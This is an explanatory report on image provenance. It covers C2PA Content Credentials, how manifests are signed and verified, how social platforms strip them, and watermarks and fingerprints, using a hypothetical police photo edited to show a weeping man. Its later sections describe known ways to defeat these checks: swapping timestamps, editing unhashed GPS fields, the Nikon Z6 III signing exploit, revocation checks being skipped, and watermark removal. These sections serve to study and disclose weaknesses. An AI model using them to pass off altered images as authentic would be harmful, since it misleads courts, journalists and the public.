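Forensic examiners would object that they never rely on one score. They look at noise, compression, shadows, metadata and the file's history, and several weak signs together can be strong evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply, so two independent flags with a ratio of 16 each would raise a 2% chance of alteration to 84%.

Combining results from several detectors, or from several copies of an image, helps less when their errors are not independent. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of five detectors, which misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 false alarms. The errors were concentrated among heavily compressed images because three of the five detectors rely on fine detail that compression removes. Guillaro and colleagues found that averaging the scores of all the copies of a viral image was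 no better than testing one copy at random, and that it reduced one detector's performance to chance.

Several signs of editing are stronger evidence together when no single cause other than an edit could easily produce them all. An example is a shadow that falls the wrong way, a sensor pattern that breaks off at the edge of a figure, and a witness who remembers nobody standing there. The arrest photograph offers much less evidence of this kind. Redrawing the whole image would remove the compression and noise traces together, and changing the person's expression would barely affect the shadows, so several tests that found nothing would count for little more than one.

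An examiner can still measure part of the ratio for this case. The speech paper stresses that the examples used to calibrate a detector should resemble the case as closely as possible. For the arrest photograph, the examiner would take a few hundred untouched pictures from the force's cameras, crop, brighten and upload them in the same way, and count how many the detector flags. This gives a false-alarm rate that the lawyer could reproduce if the force shared the pictures. The catch rate is harder to measure because the examiner would have to add weeping faces to the same pictures with several editing tools and report a separate ratio for each.

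## How a Content Credential is made and checked

A tool that checks a Content Credential only tests whether a file still matches a signed record that a camera or editing program made earlier. The examiner doesn't need the catch rates and false-alarm rates that a detector requires, but the record must predate the dispute.

C2PA, the industry group behind the credentials, revises its standard often. The steps below follow version 2.3 of its *Technical Specification*, dated January 5, 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.4 was out by July, when IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, linked to it in a guide for publishers.

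### What the camera records

Suppose the officer photographed the arrest with a Google Pixel 10. The phone's camera app adds a Content Credential to every picture, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

When the officer presses the shutter, the app writes a set of labelled statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. According to C2PA's guidance for developers, every standard manifest must include an assertion that records whether the software created the picture or opened an existing one for editing. If the software created it, a further field gives the kind of source, such as a camera or a generative AI model. Other assertions may give the camera model, the time and the place, or contain a thumbnail.

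The app also calculates a hash of the image file and stores it as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it ties the manifest to one exact file. The app then lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a block called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. A simplified manifest, modelled on C2PA's own example, might look like this:

```
Assertions
  c2pa.actions          created; source: camera
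  c2pa.metadata         camera model, 14:02, location
  c2pa.thumbnail.claim  small copy of the picture
  c2pa.hash.data        hash of the file: 9f3a...
                        skip 48,000 bytes from byte 20
Claim                   the four assertions, with a hash of each
Claim signature         made with the camera app's private key
```

If someone later changes the location, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they correct the hash as well, the claim no longer matches the signature, and they can't make a new signature without the key.

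The instruction to skip 48,000 bytes is an exclusion range. The app stores the manifest inside the image file, so hashing the whole file is impractical because the hash would have to cover the manifest that contains it. The app instead leaves the manifest out of the calculation and records its location. *Class C2PA_AssertionHashData* documents a programming library that stores each range as a starting point and a length. The ranges are part of a signed assertion, so a check would detect any attempt to widen them after signing.

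Since version 2.2, from May 2025, software may also exclude from the hash the sections of a file that hold ordinary metadata, such as a caption. A press office can then correct a spelling mistake in the caption without breaking the credential. It could also replace the caption with a false one, and the hash would still match. Someone checking the picture should therefore rely on the time and place in the signed assertions and ignore any that appear only in the excluded sections.

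### Whom the signature identifies

A signature is useful only if the checker knows whose key made it. A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links a key to its holder. C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities, and a checking tool accepts a signature if its certificate leads back to one of them.

Since version 2.0, from January 2024, the certificates on this list have identified hardware and software, not people or organisations. The signature on the arrest photograph would therefore identify the camera app but would not show that the phone belonged to the police.

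The force can add its name in an "identity assertion", which carries a second signature made with a separate certificate. IPTC says these certificates cost from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. It also runs a list that checking tools can use to recognise verified news publishers. A police force is not a news publisher, so a tool would need some other basis for accepting its certificate.

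Products get their signing certificates through C2PA's Conformance Program. Developers sign a legal agreement and explain how their product creates and protects its keys, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that Adobe founded to promote the technology. Each certificate is marked with one of two security grades, called assurance levels. Level 1 is for software such as editing tools and cloud services, while Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the private key, according to *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* by SSL.com, which sells certificates.

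Young and colleagues associate these levels with version 2.3 of the standard, but the levels are slightly older. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes both as part of the program's launch, and the Pixel 10's camera app had reached Level 2 by September 2025. Young and colleagues do credit version 2.3 with a narrower change, which is that a device that signs offline can now obtain a certificate reflecting how secure the device is. They think ordinary offline cameras, which lack a protected hardware area for signing, cannot support high-confidence results, and they want checking tools to distinguish strong signatures from weak ones.

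Google (2025) cautions that the security of any claim, even at Level 2, depends on the phone's app and operating system having the latest security patches. In a dispute, the lawyer could reasonably ask whether the force kept its phones updated.

### What a trusted timestamp adds

The time in the camera's assertions normally comes from the device's own clock, which may be wrong. A trusted timestamp instead comes from an outside service, a time-stamping authority, which signs a hash of the record together with the current time. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these services.

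Timestamps mainly keep old credentials usable. Certificates expire, but a timestamp lets a tool confirm years later that the signer's certificate was valid when the software signed the picture.

Trusted timestamps could also ease the lawyer's doubts about a camera file that the police force produces a week into the argument. A timestamp from two minutes after the arrest would rule out any alteration during that week. It would show only that the signed record existed by then, not when the officer took the picture.

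Version 2.2 also lets software add a timestamp later through an "update manifest", which adds information without changing the picture. A timestamp that the force adds only after the lawyer complains proves nothing about the days before.

### What editing software adds

The press officer now opens the photograph in an editor that supports C2PA, crops it, brightens it and replaces the calm face with a weeping one. When it saves the file, the editor creates a second manifest with its own assertions, hash and signature, and keeps the camera's manifest beside it. An "ingredient" assertion in the new manifest refers to the camera's manifest.

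The editor's manifest lists the actions: opened, cropped, adjusted, edited with AI. It can also mark the region that each action affected. Version 2.3 recommends that software state whether its list of actions is complete. Without that statement, a list with only the crop and the brightening would look complete.

Only the hash in the newest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest, can match the published file. The camera's signature still verifies, but the published file no longer contains the bytes that the camera hashed. The editing software should have checked the camera's file when opening it and stored the result, so the lawyer has to rely on the software for that step. He needs the camera's file to repeat the check himself.

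He may not need it to see what changed. If the camera's manifest includes a thumbnail, the edited file still contains it, covered by the camera's signature, and the thumbnail shows a calm man.

The press officer can remove the thumbnail, however. C2PA allows software to redact assertions from earlier manifests, partly to protect people whom a location or picture might expose. The software must record what kind of assertion it removed, and it may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding. The lawyer would see that a thumbnail had been removed and could ask why.

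Because few tools handle redaction well yet, IPTC recommends that news publishers instead strip every existing credential before publication and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This is sensible for a newspaper protecting a source. But if a police force accused of altering a photograph did the same, it would discard the camera's record, which is the evidence a critic most needs.

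### How a tool checks the file

The lawyer loads the published picture into a checking tool, such as IPTC's Origin Verify. Under version 2.3, the tool works through these steps:

1. It finds the active manifest and reads the claim.
2. It verifies the signature and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a trust list.
3. It checks any timestamp, and whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
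4. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
5. It checks the manifests of any ingredients, such as the camera's original.
6. It hashes the file, leaving out the exclusion ranges, and compares the result with the hard binding.

Anyone can create a key and sign a picture with it. A signature can therefore be mathematically sound but come from an unknown signer, so C2PA distinguishes a "valid" manifest from a "trusted" one. Operators can also configure their tools with their own trust lists, so two tools may give different results for the same file.

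Posting a picture online often removes its manifest. A tool may then be able to find a stored copy of the manifest through a fingerprint or watermark. C2PA calls these soft bindings because, unlike hard bindings, they can survive cropping and compression. Since the matches can be wrong, IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with the manifest so that a person can check them.

The recovered manifest contains a hash of the original file, which a compressed copy will not match. The lawyer would learn which signed picture the copy probably came from, but he would have to compare the two by eye to see whether anyone had changed the face.

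### What a passed check establishes

If every step succeeds, the lawyer knows that someone with access to a trusted product's private key signed these statements about these bytes, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the bytes outside the exclusion ranges.

The signed statements may be wrong. A camera set to the wrong date will sign that date, and an editing program that lists its actions incorrectly will sign the incorrect list. Golaszewski and colleagues go further, arguing that design flaws make C2PA unfit, for now, for journalism or legal evidence.

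The arrest photograph could reach the lawyer in any of four forms:

| File | Face | Signature | Hash | Edits on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera file, untouched | Calm | Verifies | Matches | None |
| Edited, with every step recorded | Weeping | Both verify | Matches the editor's manifest | Crop, brightening, AI edit |
| Edited without a record, old manifest left in | Weeping | Camera's verifies | Does not match | None |
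| Edited without a record, manifest removed | Weeping | None | Nothing to compare | None |

The untouched camera file passes the check and is a strong reference original, especially if it was timestamped promptly. The lawyer can use it only if the force releases it.

The image with the honestly recorded edit also passes the check, although the man never wept. Anyone who takes a pass to mean "genuine" will believe he did, and a tool that displayed only the signer and the date would make that mistake more likely. The lawyer has to open the list of actions to find the AI edit, then decide whether it matters, using the thumbnail if there is one.

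If the press officer used software that ignores C2PA but leaves the old manifest in place, the check fails at the last step. When Android Authority, a technology site, attached a mismatched credential to an AI-edited picture, Google Photos reported the media information as "missing, modified, or unrecognized", and the Content Credentials site labelled the picture "tampered with". The same mismatch would appear if the press officer had only brightened the photograph, so the warning alone is weak evidence that the face was altered. But the camera's manifest is still intact, and an examiner could extract its thumbnail and see the calm expression.

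With the manifest removed, the tool has nothing to check, and the photograph looks like one from a camera that doesn't sign. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will eventually be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy. That inference is reasonable only if the issuer normally signs its images and the copy comes straight from the issuer. The lawyer has good reason to demand the camera file if the force signs every photograph on its website except this one, but he learns almost nothing from the missing credential if the force signs only one in ten.

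## What happens to credentials when an image is posted online

An ordinary upload can strip the manifest from a photograph, so a missing manifest does not by itself show that somebody removed it to hide an edit. When the police force posts its arrest photograph on a social network, the network's software unpacks the file, makes copies in several sizes, compresses each one and saves them as new files. If the software copies only the pixels, the new files have no manifest, although the file that the force uploaded still does.

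If the network copied the manifest to the resized file, the file would still fail the hash check. To keep the credential working, the network would have to record the resizing in a new manifest, sign it, and keep the force's manifest as an ingredient, as an editing program does. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. A screenshot has no manifest either, because the phone makes a new file from whatever is on its display.

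The force's own website can also lose the credential. Publishing systems often generate several versions of each picture for different screens, and the servers that deliver them may drop metadata. IPTC advises publishers to configure their systems to keep metadata and to sign every version. It calls C2PA metadata "removable by design" because many legitimate tools remove metadata and preventing removal could harm compatibility and users' control over their files.

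Platforms were removing metadata long before generative AI. IPTC tested them in 2013, 2016 and 2019. Its *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019) describes how members uploaded a picture with known values in many metadata fields, then checked what remained. In 2016, IPTC tested 15 sites and found that some of the most popular removed copyright and identification details. But it also reported that Facebook writes its own values into pictures, one of which seems to stay the same when another user uploads the picture again. A platform that can do this could keep other people's metadata too.

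### Three ways to treat a credential

Suppose the press officer's editing software accurately recorded the AI edit to the man's face, and the force posts the signed file. If the platform discards the manifest unread, viewers see a weeping man with no sign of the edit. If it reads the manifest, labels the post "AI" and then discards the manifest, viewers learn that AI played some part but not that it changed the face, and they lose the camera's thumbnail of the calm man. The lawyer can check the record himself only if the platform keeps the manifest and lets viewers open it.

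Outsiders can't easily tell whether a platform ignores manifests or reads them without telling users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

AI labels also do nothing to show that a photograph is genuine. If the force posts an unaltered, signed picture, a platform that uses credentials only to find AI content will show it exactly as it shows an unsigned one.

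### What the tests found

In October 2025, a reporter generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that it carried a Content Credential naming OpenAI as the issuer. The Washington Post then posted the clip with default settings on eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential and gave users no other way to see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, labeling the clip "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. The label did not mention AI.

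The test used only one video, and a photograph might have fared differently. Meta and Pinterest had promised to use metadata to label AI images, not videos, so the result doesn't show that they broke their promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video.

Indicator ran larger tests of labelling. In the first, that same month, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools. For the second, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

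These audits measured only whether a label appeared, so they can't show whether the credential survived. A platform could label every AI image correctly while stripping every manifest.

IPTC (2026) found that much of the failure in the March results came from platforms reading different kinds of metadata. OpenAI and Google record the use of AI inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta puts the same information in an unsigned metadata field that IPTC defined. Of the two, LinkedIn seems to read only the manifest and Instagram only the field. Pinterest reads both, but it missed Google's images because Google writes more complex manifests than OpenAI does.

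This would explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, since each recognised the output of two companies out of three. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. That would produce more labels, but labels based on the unsigned field are weak evidence in a dispute because anyone can add or delete that field.

Young and colleagues also followed one image with a credential, made in Microsoft Designer, across five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credential icon automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed their labels after the person posting had switched on an AI disclosure.

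### What each platform does now

LinkedIn comes closest to preserving the record. It puts a "cr" icon on images with valid credentials, and clicking the icon shows the tool used and the owner of the signing certificate. But IPTC reported in July 2026 that the displayed image carries no C2PA data, so nobody can download it and check its credentials elsewhere. The lawyer would have to rely on LinkedIn's reading of the manifest. That is better than relying on the police, since LinkedIn has no stake in the arrest, but he still could not see any evidence LinkedIn chose not to display.

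TikTok reads credentials when users upload files and uses them to label AI content. When it adopted the technology in 2024, it said the credentials would stay on content after download, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*. More than a year later, The Washington Post found no credential on its clip. On July 27, 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved from general member to its steering committee, where it will help guide the standard's technical development. C2PA also reported that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items. That total combines credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that users add themselves, so it doesn't show how many labels came from credentials or how much AI content went unlabelled.

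Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, joined the C2PA steering committee in September 2024. The Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* stated that Meta was already using Content Credentials to help label AI images. IPTC's reading of the 2026 audit suggests that Instagram was not using them for this purpose.

Meta now makes users more responsible for labelling AI content. On December 2, 2026, Instagram said it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos that users had not labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Earlier that year, a Meta help page had exempted images from the labelling requirement. Facebook introduced a similar rule and will restrict the whole page of anyone who repeatedly fails to label AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). The rules depend on Meta's own systems to find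 unlabelled posts. Instagram acknowledged that these systems may make mistakes and lets users ask for a review.

A public body that posts an altered photograph on Instagram would risk losing recommendations, but its followers would still see the picture and newspapers could still copy it. An honest agency could also lose reach if the system misjudged a night-time photograph.

X belonged to C2PA when it was Twitter and left after Elon Musk bought it. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes labels that X is testing, which its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, presented in November 2026. They explain why X's automated system flagged a post as AI and how the user applied AI. Unlike a bare label, an explanation gives the poster something specific to contest, but it is still a detector's output rather than a signed record. When the White House used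 X to post an image altered to show Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping, other users added the correction.

YouTube, which Google owns, uses C2PA data to identify footage that came from a camera. None of these tests covered Truth Social, where President Trump posted his altered photograph with Xi Jinping. Google's tool could still identify OpenAI's involvement in the picture of the White House column after Trump had posted it there. If the people who ran the check used the posted copy, either a watermark or some metadata probably survived. Anyone with an account could test whether Truth Social preserves credentials by posting a signed picture, downloading it and running it through a checking tool.

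The table's findings on credential removal come from the Washington Post's October 2025 test, except the LinkedIn finding, which IPTC confirmed in 2026. California will require large platforms to retain provenance data, where feasible, from January 2027.

| Platform | The credential | What viewers may see | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Removed | AI labels from automated detection, in testing | Left C2PA |
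| Facebook | Removed | AI label, added by the user or by Meta | Label AI images; steering committee seat |
| Instagram | Removed, apparently unread | AI label, added by the user or by Meta | Label AI images; steering committee seat |
| TikTok | Read, then removed | AI label | Keep credentials on downloads; steering committee seat |
| LinkedIn | Read, then removed from the displayed copy | Icon with the tool and certificate owner | Label AI images and video |
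| YouTube | Read, then removed | AI notice, or a notice that a camera made the footage | Explain how content was made; steering committee seat through Google |
| Truth Social | Untested | Unclear | Unclear |

### How a watermark leads back to a manifest

A checking tool can recover a lost manifest only if someone stored a copy before the platform removed it. When the editing software signs the photograph, it would send the manifest to an online database and hide an identification number in the pixels as an invisible watermark. A tool would later read the number from the posted copy and look up the matching manifest. The watermark holds only a number because the manifest would not fit. The manifest in the earlier example took up 48,000 bytes, or 384,000 bits, while an invisible watermark typically holds a few dozen to a few hundred bits.

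SynthID, Google's watermark, is proprietary, but modern watermarking systems generally use two neural networks trained together. The encoder represents a string of bits as tiny changes across an image's pixels, and the decoder is trained to recover them. During training, the developers crop, blur and compress the marked images before the decoder processes them. The training rewards correct decoding and penalises visible changes, so the encoder learns to spread the signal in patterns that survive ordinary handling.

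Watermark detection is probabilistic. Suppose, for illustration, that a watermark has 40 bits and the decoder counts a picture as marked if at least 32 match. In an unmarked picture, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, so about one picture in 11,000 would reach 32. Compression might leave only 30 matching bits in a marked picture. Lowering the cut-off to 30 would catch it, but would also raise the false alarm rate to about one in 900. A damaged copy close to the cut-off could pass one test and fail the next, which is one possible reason for the inconsistent SynthID results on the Levy Armstrong picture.

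An identification number has to be exactly right, because one wrong bit would make it point to another manifest or to none. Designers can use some of the bits to correct errors, which leaves fewer for the number itself.

Heavy compression, strong filters and substantial edits can weaken SynthID watermarks, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. Its staff also saw the SynthID checker fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. EBU Spotlight cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that its watermark survives common edits but that heavy cropping may remove it. Skilled attackers can remove watermarks even more easily. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of image quality, and in which ordinary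 editing with a diffusion model broke watermarks designed to survive normal distortions.

That last finding matters for official images because an edit that regenerates the whole picture could erase a watermark that the force's software had placed in the original. If the edit was made with a tool from Google or OpenAI (which now also uses SynthID), the new picture should carry that company's watermark instead.

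Public checkers for these marks are still patchy. Google's works through its Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's handles still images and audio but not video, and Meta and TikTok offer previews. Each looks mainly for its own company's marks. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS surveyed 13 AI providers and found that seven had no dedicated public checker. Only one of the other six had a checker that correctly identified every image from the company's own tool.

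As with a detector, unlimited queries to a public watermark checker help attackers, who can use them to remove or forge the mark. Adobe published the full design of its TrustMark watermark, so IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss. A secret design is harder to attack, but it requires people who distrust the issuer to trust the company that runs the decoder.

The number of competing watermarking systems also makes checking harder, because C2PA's rules currently require a checking tool to query every registered service in turn. IPTC describes a proposal to add a simple open mark that would tell the tool which service to query, but the technical standard does not yet include it.

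### How a fingerprint leads back to a manifest

A fingerprint is computed from the picture and adds nothing to it, so no platform can strip it. A simple version shrinks the photograph to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and makes a 64-bit code by writing a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Compressing or resizing the photograph barely changes the code, so a program can search a database for codes that differ in only a few places. More elaborate versions use wave patterns or machine learning.

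In the arrest photograph, the man's face fills about half a percent of the frame, and each square of the grid covers about 1.6%. Replacing his calm face with a weeping one would probably not change any bit of the fingerprint. Young and colleagues warn that a small change can alter what a picture means without altering its fingerprint, so a match is no evidence that the picture is unaltered. This insensitivity would still help the lawyer, because a search with the weeping version could find the record of the calm one.

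An attacker can also construct two different pictures that share a fingerprint. Storing thumbnails lets a person catch such false matches but makes the database more expensive to run. A fingerprint will not connect the official photograph to a neighbour's video of the same scene, because a different angle gives a different grid.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence each combination of results deserves. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company creates and signs the media on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, records a fingerprint and links all three to a stored manifest. A checking tool can then find the manifest attached and matching the file, attached but not matching, or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible outcomes, such as leading to a matching manifest, leading to one that does not match,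 or being unreadable. In theory that makes 75 combinations, of which the researchers list 60.

Only 20 of the 60 combinations earned high confidence. In 16 of these, the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, so the watermark and fingerprint make no difference. In the other four, the file's manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A fingerprint alone never earned high confidence.

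The proportion is not a success rate, because the combinations are not equally common. Young and colleagues expect most files to show no trace of provenance until more companies adopt C2PA. All 20 successes depend on a hash match, so the file must be an exact copy of what the signer produced. A watermark can therefore restore full confidence if a website removes only the manifest or somebody replaces it with a false one, but not if a social network has compressed the picture, which is how most people see official images.

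For a compressed copy, a readable watermark and a matching fingerprint together yield the result "media modified", with low confidence. The tool cannot tell whether the image was only compressed or a face was replaced. Young and colleagues would reserve such results, like fingerprint matches, for forensic investigators. This protects people scrolling through a feed, who might take a weak match as proof, but it doesn't suit the lawyer, who needs the tool to find the earlier picture rather than authenticate the posted one.

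Suppose the force had stored the camera file's manifest, including its thumbnail, and watermarked the photograph before the press officer edited it. If the press officer pasted in a new face, the watermark in the rest of the picture would probably survive and lead to the thumbnail of the calm man. If an AI model redrew the whole frame, the watermark might be gone, but a fingerprint search could still find the same record. Either way, the lawyer would have to persuade the force or the database's operator to let him search, and the search would work only if the force had stored the manifest before anyone complained.

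## How a valid credential can mislead

When a checking tool reports that a credential is valid, it has confirmed a signature and a hash. A viewer may also conclude that the date is right, that a camera captured the scene, or that nobody used AI. Those conclusions can be wrong even when the tool works as designed. In some tests, C2PA's own guarantees have failed too.

### What the security analysis tested

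Golaszewski and colleagues published the most thorough test in April 2026. One of them, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-analysis service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026), the Maryland university where most of the team works. The team examined version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, several checking tools, and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program that certifies products. They also used formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically and searching for sequences of steps that break it.

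Under C2PA's two security guarantees, a conforming tool should detect any change to the signed statements or to the protected part of the file. The researchers added three goals they consider essential: the signer and the checker should agree on the time of signing, conforming tools should agree with one another, and a tool should detect a change anywhere in the file. They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five.

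That verdict is sweeping partly because a single weakness, the acceptance of compromised certificates, defeats all five goals. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the cryptography is "battle tested" and blame the way C2PA has put it together. In September 2025, C2PA (2025) answered earlier critics by defending its certificates as the same technology that has protected web browsers and PDF signatures for decades. Both positions can be right, because a system can use sound cryptography and still be insecure.

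### Dates that someone can replace

The camera's signature protects the picture and the statements attached to it, and the trusted timestamp protects the signature. But nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp on a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date without a warning. The credential therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone will agree on when the software signed the file.

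This weakness affects the camera file that the police force produces a week into the argument. An honest time-stamping authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement timestamp should be later than the original. The force could not easily backdate a new picture this way, and a timestamp from two minutes after the arrest would still be good evidence. But someone trying to discredit a genuine file could replace its timestamp and circulate a copy that seems to date from after the lawyer's complaint.

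Viewers could not tell that copy from one whose timestamp was late for a legitimate reason. C2PA allows late timestamps because a camera without an internet connection cannot reach a time-stamping authority when it takes the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend also recording the time in a signed assertion, which nobody could swap.

### The Arizona picture that stopped validating

Credentials can also fail even if the file hasn't been altered. The Arizona Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, ran a pilot program with C2PA. One of its signed pictures passed the check in January 2025, but a year later the Verify tool and Adobe's Content Authenticity Inspect both rejected the unchanged file.

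Golaszewski and colleagues found that some signed media became unverifiable within months, and they attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so an election office could comply with the law and still end up with an archive of pictures that no longer pass verification. A critic who sees an official picture fail the check may well suspect tampering.

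A trusted timestamp prevents this kind of expiry, but software can add one after signing only while the signer's certificate is still valid. Expiry may not fully explain what happened with Arizona's picture. C2PA also replaced an unofficial trust list with a public one in 2025, and a tool that switched lists might stop recognising an older signer.

Expiry has one benefit for photographers. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, notes that human rights researchers worry about long chains of credentials being used to profile the people who take pictures. A chain that stops validating within a year is less useful for profiling.

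### The Nikon Z6 III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need people to trust their pictures. About a week later, while the feature was officially still in beta, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could sign a photograph it should have refused. Its multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, accepted an image from a camera without credentials, and the combined picture passed the check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

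Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service, according to notices reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Horshack then got his camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was genuine and the hash matched the file, but the credential falsely implied that the camera had photographed the scene, which is what a newspaper or a court would care about.

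Later that month, Nikon emailed users to say that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was the right response, but it also meant that photographers who had used the camera honestly lost their proof. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation itself to November 2025.

Revocation works only if checking tools look for it. Horshack found that the available tools did not by default. When he forced a tool to check, his pictures failed validation, as they should. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to change the default. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

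The problem continued after the news coverage ended. Golaszewski and colleagues (2026) ran a Z6 III picture of this kind through two conforming tools. Adobe's Inspect marked the signature valid and Verifieddit marked it invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Nikon promised to announce when the service resumes, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so.

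If the police force had photographed the arrest with a Z6 III in September 2025, the photo's credential would now be weak evidence of authenticity, but the tool the lawyer used might not show this.

### Why checking for revocation is optional

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is to ask the certificate authority about one certificate, which reveals to the authority that somebody is examining a picture signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer that tools download a list of all revoked certificates, without revealing which one they are checking, but C2PA forbids such lists.

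The privacy argument is weak for web-based checking tools. McCollum summarises the researchers' finding that these services already receive the full image, its provenance metadata, the user's IP address and the time of the check.

C2PA recommends that signing software fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, either at signing or afterwards. The stored status shows that the certificate was in good standing when it was checked. This would not have flagged the pug picture, because Nikon had not yet revoked Horshack's certificate when his camera signed it.

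Members of C2PA have proposed stronger safeguards. Young and colleagues want the group to update its trust lists after every incident. They describe an attacker who signs an AI image with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a statement that a camera took it. A checking tool can catch this only if someone has noticed and reported the theft.

Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, includes a test in its *Camera Authenticity Solution* for whether the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. This guards against someone using a camera that signs its images to photograph a fake picture on a monitor, a simpler trick than exploiting a fault like Nikon's. The test would not catch such a fault if the fake never passed through the lens. It also would not distinguish a staged arrest from a real one, since both are three-dimensional.

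### Locations outside the protected part

Software can leave some sections of a file out of the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS location in such a section. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from this phone, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming tool, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

C2PA's guarantee never covered the excluded sections, so changing them does not break it. The researchers think people need a stronger guarantee that nobody has changed anything in the file, which C2PA does not provide here. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since a photographer may need to remove a location to protect someone. The researchers suggest handling such removals with additional signatures instead.

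A false location would hardly affect the dispute over the weeping man, because nobody disagrees about where the police arrested him. But it could decide a dispute over which village a destroyed building in an army's photograph stood in. Young and colleagues propose that tools display only signed information. They apply this to conventional metadata such as a capture date, which an attacker could change to pass off a past catastrophe as a current event.

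### Tools that contradict one another

The Nikon picture was one example of a wider problem. Golaszewski and colleagues found that widely used tools could give opposite verdicts on the same file, and even disagree about whether AI had generated it. They trace this to manifests that omit information such as the version of the standard, rules that leave tools too much freedom, and a certification process that relies largely on developers' reports about their own products and doesn't examine the code.

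The C2PA side describes certification very differently. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the Conformance Program ensures that implementations behave "consistently and predictably". C2PA says the program allows for third-party testing. Two certified tools disagreeing about one picture is enough to refute the claim that the program ensures consistency, though it does not show how often such disagreements happen.

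In the arrest dispute, the force could publish a screenshot from the tool that accepts its photograph, and the lawyer could publish one from the tool that rejects it. To compare their results, both sides would need to state which tool, version and trust list they used.

### What C2PA has changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard incorporate some of their suggestions. They write that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA's description of version 2.3 focuses on live video, more file types, links to information stored in the cloud and a clearer editing history. The clearer history is useful in a dispute because it gives viewers more specific details about changes such as resizing and redaction.

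C2PA had posted no response to the study on its news page as of July 31, 2026. The closest thing to a reply is the earlier paper from September 2025, which distinguishes the standard from the products that implement it and points out that a badly built product will not work as intended. That is a fair defence of the standard over the fault in Nikon's camera, but not over the checking tools that ignored the revocation, because the standard allows them to ignore it.

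### A clean manifest on a watermarked AI image

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) describe a picture with a valid manifest that describes ordinary human editing and an invisible watermark in its pixels that identifies it as AI-generated. They call this the Integrity Clash. Unlike the weaknesses discussed so far, it doesn't require a compromised certificate, a replaced date or a gap in protection.

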